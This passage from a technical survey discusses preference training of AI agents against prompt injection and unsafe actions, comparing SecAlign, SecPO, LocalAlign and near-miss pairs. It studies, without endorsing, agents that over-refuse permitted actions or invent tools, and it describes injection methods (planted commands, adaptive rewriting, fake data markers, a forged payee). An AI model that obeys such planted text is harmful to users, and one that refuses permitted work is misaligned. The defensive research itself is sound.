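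A further stage of reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts, raised the smaller model's safety score by 13.6 points and the larger model's by 9.3. Skipping DPO before this stage lowered the final scores by only 2.7 and 1.9 points, respectively. In this pipeline, the scripted pairs contributed much less than training on the model's own output.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used preference pairs to train a model not to invent tools it doesn't have, a failure closer to real tool use. They started from ReCall-7B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before calling tools. When they gave it no tools and asked for something that required one, it invented a tool or a tool's output in 90.2% of cases. When they gave it only an irrelevant tool, it misused that tool or invented another every time.

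The preference data covers two situations. If the necessary tool is missing, the chosen response says so and the rejected one fabricates the tool and its result. If the tool is available, the chosen response calls it and the rejected one evasively refuses. The second kind of pair is meant to prevent over-avoidance, in which an agent withholds an action it is allowed to take.

| | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
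|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The percentages are rates of invented or misused tools. DPO worked far better than the written instruction, but the model still hallucinated more than it had before reinforcement learning and lost about half the skill it had gained. Yin and colleagues suggest the model became too cautious. The score alone isn't enough to confirm this, because it would also fall if the model called tools as often as before but less competently.

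### Safety data without rejected actions

*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, ACL 2026) describes a pipeline that automatically generates unsafe actions but leaves them out of the training loss, so they don't serve as negatives. A language model writes user requests that could lead to a given harm, and an agent attempts them in a simulated environment. When an evaluator model flags an action as unsafe, the pipeline saves the history leading up to it. Another model criticizes the action, and the agent tries again until the evaluator accepts the result. Training then raises the probability of the safe action given that history.

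So the method uses the unsafe action only to locate a risky situation. On 50 scenarios from ToolEmu, it raised the share of safe first attempts from 20% to 58% for Llama3.1-8B and from 36% to 78% for GLM-4-9B. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether adding the flagged actions as rejected ones would have helped further. Their results show that an agent can become much safer without rejected examples. The comparison between StruQ and SecAlign shows that such examples can still help against prompt injection.

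### Coverage, cost and labels

The main argument for scripting harmful actions is that it covers failures the agent rarely produces. If an agent empties an account once in 10,000 ordinary runs, developers would need about a million runs to collect 100 examples, and they couldn't allow those runs on real accounts at all. A designer can write 100 examples without waiting for the agent to fail.

Rejecting an action that the agent almost never takes removes very little probability, as the example with three actions showed. Any larger benefit has to come from generalization to other actions or from situations in which the action becomes likely. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign script both the error and a situation that makes it likely. A model would hardly ever answer a request for code with a remark about dinosaurs, but a planted question about dinosaurs makes that response common. In AlpacaFarm, a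 test of general instructions, the undefended Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct obeyed injections in 95.7% of cases.

Training can also generalise beyond the scripted examples. Meta-SecAlign's training data contained no tool calls, yet the defence lowered attack success on agent tasks. The commands used in training always appeared at the beginning or end of the data, but when Chen and colleagues blended commands into news articles, attack success still fell from 52.9% to zero.

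Scripting also takes little time or money. SecAlign's labels require nothing beyond the dataset, and Meta-SecAlign adds two generated responses per pair. The more elaborate SafeAgent pipeline takes about a minute and $0.10 per scenario, whereas Zhou and colleagues estimate that manual annotation takes 0.3 hours.

Scripted labels are reliable when the rule is simple enough to build into the training data. Sampled behaviour needs a judge, which can make mistakes. In *SafeAgent*, the automatic evaluator and people agreed on safety with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People agreed with each other at 0.63. SecAlign avoids this problem because its rule, to ignore every instruction in the input data, has no exceptions. Real tasks do have exceptions, for example when a user asks the agent to follow the directions in a file. Under SecAlign's rule, that correct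 behaviour would be labelled as rejected.

### Narrow targets and unnatural wording

This control limits training to a narrow set of errors. SecAlign picks its planted commands at random, so they are almost always unrelated to the user's task. A model can do well in such training just by detecting a change of subject, and Meta-SecAlign is indeed weak when the attacker's goal is close to the correct answer. Pairs that are easy to tell apart tend to produce shortcuts like this, as happened with the habit of ignoring the last instruction.

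Letting the model write its own responses removes differences in style, but the content may still be unlike anything the agent would produce. Meta-SecAlign generates the rejected response by showing the model only the planted command, so the response ignores the user's task. An agent that falls for an injection may instead carry out both the user's task and the attacker's command.

### SecPO and the insecure reference model

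Meta-SecAlign's low attack success rates were mostly measured with fixed injections. Adaptive attacks, which revise the injection after seeing how the model responds, break it most of the time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose in *SecPO* that this happens because the simulated attacks in training were too weak and because DPO measures progress against the wrong reference model.

DPO holds the agent close to the reference model. In Meta-SecAlign, that is the undefended model reading the injected input, whose behaviour training should remove. Chen and colleagues ask what an ideal reference would do. On clean input it would behave like the undefended model, and on injected input it would behave as if the injection weren't there. Nobody has such a model, but its output probabilities during training are available, because the developers made each injected input $x_{\text{inj}}$ from a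 clean one, $x_{\text{clean}}$. They only have to give the undefended model the clean version. With $M_\theta(x)$ for the agent's model margin on input $x$, and $M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ for the undefended model's, the SecPO loss is

$$
-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,M_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{\text{clean}})\,]\big).
$$

The DPO loss has $M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{\text{inj}})$ in place of $M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{\text{clean}})$. For any one pair, both losses push the weights in the same direction, and only the strength of the push differs. Suppose the undefended model gives these log-probabilities, which are invented:

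| Input | Correct response | Response to the planted command | Model margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −40 | −150 | 110 |
| Injected | −60 | −30 | −30 |

With $\beta=0.1$, DPO starts this pair at a weight of 0.5. The weight drops to 0.12 by the time the model margin reaches −10, even though the agent is still about 22,000 times more likely to give the wrong response than the correct one. SecPO starts the pair at a weight of almost 1, which falls to one half only when the model margin reaches 110, the undefended model's margin on clean input. SecPO therefore keeps a high weight on the pairs in which the injection changes the model's preference most.

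The other change is adversarial training. For each example, one model repeatedly rewrites the injection, the model in training responds, and a judge model picks out the injections that work best. Chen and colleagues ran this search while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reused the resulting data for Qwen3.6-27B. They then tested both models on instruction-following tasks against three kinds of adaptive attack that training hadn't included. Average attack success was:

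| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| DPO with adversarial training | 28.2% | 38.0% |
| SecPO loss with adversarial training | 10.5% | 9.2% |

Stronger training attacks account for most of the improvement, and the new loss cuts the remaining failures by more than half. The comparison adds the loss after strengthening the attacks, so it doesn't show how much the loss would help with Meta-SecAlign's weaker injections. Average scores on six tests without attacks hardly changed.

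The results also held for agents. On 80 AgentDojo cases, an adaptive attack succeeded 81.3% of the time against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the full SecPO recipe. Only 2.2% of the fixed attacks on the same benchmark had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, so the fixed tests had greatly overstated its security. All the Qwen figures are for the model with reasoning mode off.

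SecPO produces the rejected response the same way Meta-SecAlign does. Much of Meta-SecAlign's weakness under adaptive attack therefore came from its training inputs and its loss, and developers could reduce that weakness without collecting the agent's own errors. But the remaining failures differ from the scripted rejected responses, which contain only the attacker's task. On DTaP, a larger benchmark of agent tasks, 140 attacks still succeeded against the defended Qwen model, and in 75 of them the agent also completed the user's task.

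## Near-miss violations as rejected trajectories

A model can learn to reject SecAlign's planted commands by noticing a change of subject. A near miss has the same task, data and format as the correct run, so that shortcut fails. The case for training on near misses is that they teach an agent where the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions lies, which it can't learn from blatant failures alone.

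Suppose the bank adds a rule that the assistant may not send more than £100 without asking, and a learner has to work out the limit from examples. Given an approved payment of £90 and a rejected one of £10,000, the learner could put the limit anywhere between the two. If the rejected payment is £101 instead, the range narrows to £11. The approved example matters as much as the rejected one, because a learner that has seen approval only for £20 may refuse £95, even if it has also seen £101 rejected.

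This learner already knows that the amount is what matters, but an agent reading a long record doesn't know which detail matters. The two runs should therefore differ in only one respect, as in Winston's arch examples.

If the claim holds for real agents, training only on blatant failures should leave subtle errors in place, and training on near misses should also prevent blatant failures that weren't in the training data. An agent trained on near misses should still carry out permitted actions close to the limit. An agent that refuses every payment over £20 breaks no rule, but it hasn't learned where the limit is.

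### Building a near miss

To build a near miss for the banking assistant, a designer copies the correct run up to the £84 payment to Northfield Energy and then changes the payment. The bill's request for payment to NF Collections must appear in both runs. If it appeared only in the rejected run, training would show the agent what not to do after reading the request, but not what to do instead.

Small differences in the edit decide what the pair teaches:

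| Change to the correct payment | Breaks the payee rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The payee becomes NF Collections | Yes | A near miss |
| The reference changes from "Electricity bill" to "Bill for electricity" | No | A harmless paraphrase |
| The amount becomes £48 | No | A mistake in reading the bill |
| The payee becomes NF Collections and the amount becomes the whole balance | Yes | A blatant failure |

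A language model prompted to alter the payment slightly could easily produce the paraphrase. DPO would then lower the probability of a correct payment because of its reference line, and the agent would learn nothing about payees. An exact repeat is less harmful, because identical texts give a DPO margin of zero and no gradient. Lee and colleagues extracted roughly 750 candidate pairs from household tasks, and in 67 of them the supposedly corrected action was the same as the rejected one. A judge model caught 60 of these, and the researchers found the other seven by hand.

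The £48 payment is wrong for an unintended reason. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a study of detecting harmful runs from a model's internal activity, sets a useful standard for matched pairs. The unsafe run must be unsafe for the intended reason, and the two runs must match in everything else a reader could use to tell them apart. As a placebo, the study also makes the same kind of edit to a tool the agent doesn't use. A detector that reacts to the placebo has only learned to detect edits. For the banking assistant, a designer could put the NF Collections line in a bill the user didn't ask about and check that the agent still pays the right one.

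#### Changing the context instead of the action

A designer can also keep the action the same and change the context that makes it wrong. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents act under risk, keeps every thought and tool call in a run word for word and edits the surrounding context until the same behaviour changes from safe to unsafe, or the reverse. For example, the £84 payment to NF Collections would have followed the rule if the user had asked the assistant to make it.

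*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, calls the harmless version of a scenario its "safe twin". The twin keeps the task, tools and complexity comparable and changes only the factor that matters for safety. The benchmark puts both versions in the training set or both in the test set, because an agent trained on one could recognize the other in testing.

DPO compares two texts for the same input, so the two versions need separate pairs. The payment to NF Collections is the rejected action in one pair and the chosen action in the other, where the rejected action might be a needless refusal. An agent that had only learned to avoid the name "NF Collections" would get the second pair wrong. Many real cases also depend on context. In 390 of 743 candidate pairs, Lee and colleagues needed an earlier action or state to determine why the rejected action was unsafe.

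The task must also have a safe solution. *AURA-Eval* distinguishes situations where at least one action fulfils the request safely from those where every action that fulfils it is unsafe. If the user tells the assistant to pay whoever the bill names, and the bank's rule forbids that, the chosen run can only refuse or ask for a name. The pair then contrasts paying with not paying, and the agent may learn to avoid payments in general.

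#### Finding and checking near misses

Developers can search existing runs for near misses, but suitable pairs are rare. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) searched 66,000 software-engineering runs for pairs that changed the same function in the same version of a program to fix different but related problems, and only about 1,000 pairs passed the filters. Those pairs were for training a model to use context. For safety training, one run in each pair would also have to break a rule.

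*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) searches a library of 16,000 possible driving paths for ones that stay near the expert's path but fail an offline evaluation in simulation. It found at least one such path for 85.8% of its training samples. The search replaced sampling from the driving model, which can produce too little variety.

Running an edited trajectory is a good way to check it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) looks for wasted tool calls by replaying a run without the call. If the run reaches the same final state with no new errors, the call was unnecessary and can serve as a negative example. The same check would catch the banking paraphrase, which would leave the same amount in the same accounts as the correct run.

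Near misses can also differ from the correct run in timing. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge whole runs, includes refusals that come too late or are too weak but look much like good ones. In the banking example, a late refusal would be one where the agent pays NF Collections and then explains that it shouldn't have.

### LocalAlign

Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, apply this idea to prompt injection. In their example, the user asks for a true-or-false answer on whether a forecast indicates a sunny or a cloudy day, and the correct answer is "True". Ordinary training in the style of Meta-SecAlign plants an unrelated command in the data, such as a multiplication whose answer is "98". LocalAlign instead plants a command asking whether the forecast suggests rain, whose answer is "False".

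Both "98" and "False" are wrong because the model obeyed a command in the data, and neither is more harmful than the other. But a model can reject "98" because it isn't a truth value, while rejecting "False" requires it to keep track of which question it is answering.

The method has four steps:

1. **Warm-up.** The model first goes through Meta-SecAlign training on ordinary, unrelated commands.
2. **Generation.** The model reads the user's command and the data and writes a new command. The new command must belong to the same broad family of tasks and work on the same data. It must not paraphrase the original, and it must call for a meaningfully different answer.
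3. **Pairing.** The model's answer to the user's command on clean data becomes the chosen response, and its answer to the new command becomes the rejected one. The new command then goes into the data.
4. **Preference training.** The model trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO that gives closer pairs more weight.

The generation prompt doesn't show the correct answer, so the rejected answer resembles the correct one only because the two commands share a task family and data. The rejected answer is a scripted negative in the model's own words, as in Meta-SecAlign.

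The rejected response must directly answer the planted command. If Gong and colleagues had rejected any answer near the correct one, the model might have learned to ignore real changes in the data, such as a forecast that turned cloudy.

#### Why near answers should be harder to resist

The warm-up makes the correct answer more probable, and Gong and colleagues expect it to make similar answers more plausible too. They tested whether closer answers are more probable on 6,133 examples, using a model that already had SecAlign-style training. Attackers' answers tended to be more probable the closer they were to the correct one, but the correlation between distance and log-probability was only −0.22, so distance accounts for about 5% of the variation. They used the log-probability of the whole answer, which also tends to fall as answers get longer.

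They chose to harden the target because hardening the planted command would have taken too much compute. Optimizing the wording of every command token by token would take an estimated 31,928 GPU-hours, compared with about five for normal training. SecPO strengthens the commands with less compute by having a language model rewrite them.

#### Results and ablations

*InjecAgent* (2024) is the only one of the six tests outside the training distribution that gives the model tools. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 user tasks with 62 attacker goals. In one task, the user asks about a dentist's reviews, and the tool returns a review that contains the attacker's instruction.

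HotpotQA, Qasper and MMLU involve only question answering. HotpotQA's questions draw on several retrieved passages, Qasper's on scientific papers and MMLU's on general knowledge. SEP and Open-Prompt use other text tasks to test whether the model follows commands planted in its data.

The table shows attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the most effective of several fixed attacks. "Standard targets" means LocalAlign with its near targets replaced by SecAlign-style ones.

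| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign, standard targets | LocalAlign, no warm-up | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent (tools) | 81.1% | 13.5% | 21.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA | 74.0% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| Qasper | 83.0% | 45.0% | 27.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| MMLU | 90.4% | 8.2% | 14.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SEP | 91.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Open-Prompt | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

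Replacing near targets with standard ones raised attack success from 0.0% to 21.5% on InjecAgent and from 7.0% to 27.0% on Qasper. Omitting the warm-up had a smaller effect, raising attack success on HotpotQA from 8.0% to 17.0%. Every score on HotpotQA and Qasper is a whole percentage, which suggests that each has 100 test cases. With so few cases, the 9-point effect of the warm-up could be chance, but the 20-point effect of near targets on Qasper is too large to be chance.

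Nearly half of the improvement over Meta-SecAlign on Qasper comes from parts of the recipe other than near targets. With standard targets, the recipe lowers attack success from 45.0% to 27.0%, and near targets lower it further to 7.0%. On InjecAgent, the version with standard targets does worse than Meta-SecAlign, so the 21.5-point difference between the standard-target and near-target versions partly reflects a weaker comparison model. The gain over Meta-SecAlign is 13.5 points.

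The ablation also changes the model's inputs along with the answers it learns to reject, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Near targets come from planted commands that fit the user's task, while standard targets come from commands that don't.

In these results, training on near misses also protected against errors further from the correct answer. A model trained on near targets without the warm-up resisted nearly all attacks in InjecAgent, which pairs every user task with every attacker goal, so most goals are unrelated to the task. Training on unrelated targets should have prevented these attacks too, but more than a fifth still succeeded after it. A finer boundary around the correct answer therefore can't be the only reason near-target training did better. Near-target training may also have transferred better to tool results, which neither kind of training included.

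Gong and colleagues also removed the command-generation rules one at a time. Without the ban on paraphrases, attack success rose to 21.0% on HotpotQA and 23.0% on Qasper, which is consistent with the concern about careless edits. But attack success also rose, to 21.0% and 20.0%, without the rule against mentioning the original command, and that rule has little to do with nearness. The results have no error bars, so it is hard to say how much any one rule contributes.

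#### Stronger attacks and a second model

The results on Qwen3-4B-Instruct were mixed. With LocalAlign, fixed attacks succeeded in 2.0% of cases on both HotpotQA and Qasper. This was less often than on Llama, but they had succeeded in only 22.0% and 11.0% of cases on Qwen without a defence. On InjecAgent, LocalAlign protected Qwen less well than Llama. Fixed attacks on Qwen succeeded in 76.0% of cases without a defence, 43.5% with Meta-SecAlign and 4.6% with LocalAlign. When the attacker added text imitating the special markers that separate commands from data, the success rate rose to 68.2% with Meta-SecAlign and 15.7% with LocalAlign.

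An attacker trained by reinforcement learning did even better, succeeding in 97.0% of cases against the undefended model, 65.0% against Meta-SecAlign and 25.5% against LocalAlign, averaged over HotpotQA and Qasper. Near targets clearly help against such an attacker, but this test involved no tools.

The defence also covers only part of what the bank's payee rule requires. Gong and colleagues tried attacks that put false information in the data without necessarily including a command. These succeeded in 60.0% of cases without a defence and 52.6% with LocalAlign. A forged bill that prints "Payee: NF Collections" is an attack of this kind, because it can mislead the model without giving it a command.

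#### Effects on ordinary tasks

On Llama, the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 80.34% for the undefended model to 73.93%. Most of that loss was already present with Meta-SecAlign, which scored 75.23%. On Qwen, the largest fall was on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 56.74% to 49.35%, and most of that loss was also present with Meta-SecAlign. The other eight scores changed by 3 points or less, and one of them rose. Gong and colleagues call the model's usefulness comparable to that of the undefended one, which fits most of these scores but not the losses of 6 points on IFEval and 7 on MMLU-Pro.

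None of the five usefulness tests involves tools. An agent that stopped calling tools would also score 0.0% on InjecAgent, so the results can't show whether LocalAlign's agent still carries out permitted actions close to the boundary.

### Graded hardness in mathematics

Research on mathematical reasoning has compared rejected answers at several distances from the correct one. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They ran three rounds of DPO with a correct solution as the chosen answer and tried four kinds of rejected answer, from easiest to hardest:

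- an answer to a random prompt from a general chat dataset
- an answer to a different GSM8K problem
- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled from the model at temperature 1
- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at temperature 0.7

Temperature controls how randomly a model samples words, and a lower value favours the most likely ones. The harder the rejected answers were, the better the trained model solved new problems.

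The first two kinds come from datasets and the last two from the model, so they differ in origin as well as hardness. The two temperatures give a cleaner comparison because the model wrote both sets of answers to the same problems. But a lower temperature makes an answer more typical of the model, not necessarily closer to correct. Jin and colleagues' result therefore also fits the simpler explanation from the three-action example, that rejecting an error helps more when the model makes it often. In a separate test on chat prompts, lowering the temperature too far worsened performance.

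In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) select directly for closeness to a correct solution. A program compares each solution with a reference and scores it for missing steps, contradictions, wrong formulas and similar faults. It discards solutions that are nearly perfect or hopelessly wrong and keeps those with a moderate error score and a clear flaw in logic or structure.

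In one of their examples, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted total of $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20 and gives $8.00 in change instead of $9.20.

They compared about 10,000 such pairs with pairs drawn at random from the same pool, where only the final answer determined which solution was better. Accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, was:

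| Starting model, 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K: no DPO / random / near-correct | MATH: no DPO / random / near-correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.9 / 72.6 / 74.2 | 55.3 / 54.5 / 57.2 |
| Same model after fine-tuning on mathematics | 76.3 / 77.1 / 80.1 | 65.2 / 64.1 / 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 83.4 / 84.0 / 86.2 | 76.2 / 75.3 / 77.7 |

Near-correct pairs beat random ones by 1.6 to 3.0 points in every comparison, several times the variation between repeated runs. But Lu and colleagues also gave the near-correct pairs unequal weights, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole advantage. They suggest that random pairs harmed MATH scores because a right final answer can come from faulty reasoning. If so, part of the advantage came from more accurate labels.

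The paper is also inconsistent about which model produced the solutions. One passage attributes them to the model being trained, and another to a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper therefore can't help separate the effect of closeness from the effect of which model produced the solutions.

*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) has a model create near misses by changing a few tokens in each step of its own correct solution to introduce an error. Training then combines these edited steps with complete wrong solutions. Editing gives close control over where the correct and edited steps differ, but the model might not make those errors on its own.

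*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), a study outside both mathematics and safety, better isolates the effect of the rejected side. It trains a model to group statements by the opinion they express rather than by their wording. Each example has a statement, a second that agrees with it and a third that disagrees. In the hard version, the disagreeing statement keeps most of the original wording but reverses its stance. Switching from easy to hard disagreeing statements, with the agreeing ones unchanged, raised accuracy on hard cases from 71.1% to 78.9%. Making the agreeing statements hard as well added only one more point. This is good evidence that a close negative can teach a model the right difference, although this model compares texts rather than choosing actions.

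### Whether the results carry over to safety

The benefit of rejecting likely errors should carry over to agent safety, because it comes from how softmax distributes probability, whatever the subject. The benefit of closeness is less certain. A program can check a sum without knowing who asked for it, but whether a payment of £84 to NF Collections is right depends on who named the payee. An agent may therefore need training examples of the same action in both permitted and forbidden contexts.

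Results from general preference training also differ from those in mathematics. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that pairs whose two responses are hard to tell apart slowed training and led to worse results than easy pairs.

Mathematics tests also count errors in a way that doesn't suit agents. An agent can reduce its violations by doing less, whereas a model can't raise its mathematics score by leaving problems unanswered. Accuracy also counts all wrong answers equally, whether the model gives the change as $8.00 or $8 million. For a bank, one emptied account may matter more than a hundred payments of £84 to the wrong company. A training method that prevented many subtle errors but made blatant ones slightly more common would improve a mathematics score but could make an agent more dangerous. LocalAlign's results are somewhat reassuring because attacks with unrelated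 goals also became rarer, but only one of its tests, InjecAgent, gave the model tools it could use to do harm.

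## How near-miss pairs can weaken safety

Near misses are useful because they closely resemble the correct run, but this similarity can also make training backfire. It may leave the agent less likely to take the correct action, or the judge comparing the two runs may prefer the wrong one. If the agent can't see the fact that makes one run wrong, it can't learn the difference from the pair.

### Likelihood displacement

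Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen text's own probability, can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. The prompt contains a statement, and the model says whether it agrees. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred words and then ran DPO on a single prompt at a time:

| Model | Preferred word over rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Notable gains, apart from respellings |
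|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |

Each figure is the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as "yes" in lower case, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. The catastrophic cases in the table are those where the two words have similar meanings.

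#### Why similar pairs cause it

Before a language model predicts a token, it condenses the preceding text into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden embedding. When the chosen and rejected responses are one word each, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. The logits of other words rise to the extent that their vectors align with this difference. If the chosen and rejected words are similar, the subtraction removes what their vectors have in common, and the remainder may have little to do with the chosen word.

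Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, running from negative answers to positive ones, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. The chosen word minus the rejected word is −2 − (−3) = +1, so training moves the hidden embedding in the positive direction. If it moves by 1, each logit changes by the word's own position:

| Word | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
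|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | −2 | 85.0% | 23.5% |
| "Never" (rejected) | −3 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| "Yes" | +2 | 5.0% | 75.5% |

The loss has fallen because the model now favours "No" over "Never" by 23 to 1 instead of 8.5 to 1, but its usual answer has become "Yes". These invented numbers leave out changes to the word vectors, which would raise the chosen word's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stayed fixed, the chosen word would never lose probability, so the squeezing effect alone can't explain displacement.

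#### The CHES score

For longer texts, the similarity of the hidden embeddings matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$
\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2 .
$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen text, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected text. The first term is their inner product. A higher score predicts more displacement. The sums grow with length, which inflates the score when the rejected text is longer. A normalized version therefore uses averages instead.

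If both averages have length 10, identical texts score 0. The score is −2 when the averages have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction, and −40 when the similarity is 0.6. A clearly negative score means that training tends to make the chosen text more likely. In a near miss copied from the correct run, the hidden embeddings are identical up to the first token that differs. If that token is in the payee's name and comes late in the text, the score will usually be close to zero, and most of the increase in likelihood disappears.

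To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more its chosen answers dropped in probability, while chosen answers in the lowest-scoring group became more probable. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these drops. Developers therefore can't judge the risk from the wording alone, but they can compute CHES with just one pass of the model over the data.

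#### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same study trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one.

After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models showed similar drops on held-out requests. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the drops weren't the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness.

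In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so much of the training penalised one safe answer in favour of another. Refusal rates fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs in which both responses complied.

The pairs in this experiment resemble an agent's near-miss pairs only in that their two texts are similar. The rejected side of a near miss breaks a rule, whereas most of the rejected responses here were safe. A pair of refusals is more like a response and its harmless paraphrase, the kind of pair that careless editing produces and LocalAlign's generation rules try to exclude. Close pairs also don't always weaken safety, since attacks became much rarer in LocalAlign's results after training on near targets.

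For agents, the danger depends on where the lost probability goes. If the payment to Northfield Energy becomes less likely, the agent might write the same payment in another format, ask the user an unnecessary question, or pay someone else. The theory doesn't predict which of these will happen in a long text. Razin and colleagues note that in mathematics, where few answers are correct, almost any displacement is catastrophic. Many tool calls are similar, because only one payee and one amount are correct.

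Some pairs reverse the context, so that the same payment is chosen in one and rejected in another. According to Razin and colleagues' analysis, a chosen response loses more probability if it is also the rejected response to other prompts. These pairs are still the most direct way to teach the payee rule, but developers should watch the probabilities of the chosen actions as well as the gap between chosen and rejected ones.

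#### Filtering and changes to the loss

Filtering by CHES worked best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized scores, and training on them with DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. A set of more varied responses with human labels also avoided the problem.

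The filter tended to remove pairs with two responses of the same kind, so a simpler rule that dropped all such pairs might also have worked. Filtering has an obvious drawback for near misses because it removes the closest pairs. It would be more useful to a developer who wants to catch accidental paraphrases than to one who built the near misses deliberately.

Other remedies keep the pairs and change the loss. One adds a supervised term, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which rewards a higher probability for the chosen text. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. Cho and colleagues note that with the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the supervised term pushes up the probability of the chosen text at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. Training then becomes mostly imitation and can take the agent far from the reference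 model. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or below, the loss has the same weakness as DPO. In a near-miss pair, the supervised term also raises the probability of everything the two runs share, so it may do little to separate them.

DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the DPO margin whenever the chosen text falls below its probability under the reference model:

$$
m-\lambda\,\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right).
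$$

Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO instead limits the reward for suppressing the rejected text. It replaces $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ in the loss with the mixture $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, which can't drop to zero.

The table applies each loss to the earlier example from Cho and colleagues, in which the chosen answer starts at a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1. In both later columns the chosen answer has halved to 0.2:

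| Loss | Start: 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.01 | 0.2 / 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.616 | 0.517 |
| DPO with supervised term, $\alpha=1$ | 1.609 | 2.225 | 2.126 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | 0.693 | 0.790 | 0.671 |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.693 | 0.698 | 0.694 |

Plain DPO rewards the change both times. DPO-Positive penalizes it at first but rewards it once the rejected answer becomes improbable enough, which is Cho and colleagues' main objection to the method. The other two losses stay above their starting values. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the chosen text keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its original probability if the Bounded-DPO loss falls at every step.

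This protection also limits the training signal against near misses. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, suppressing the rejected text can add at most 0.07 to the margin, however improbable that text becomes. Developers may want a stronger push against errors the agent often makes.

Later work has proposed more remedies, but the question remains open. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single update on one pair also raised the probability of other answers that resembled the chosen one, and suggests this as a possible cause of displacement. A near miss resembles the chosen run by design, so the update might also make it somewhat more likely.

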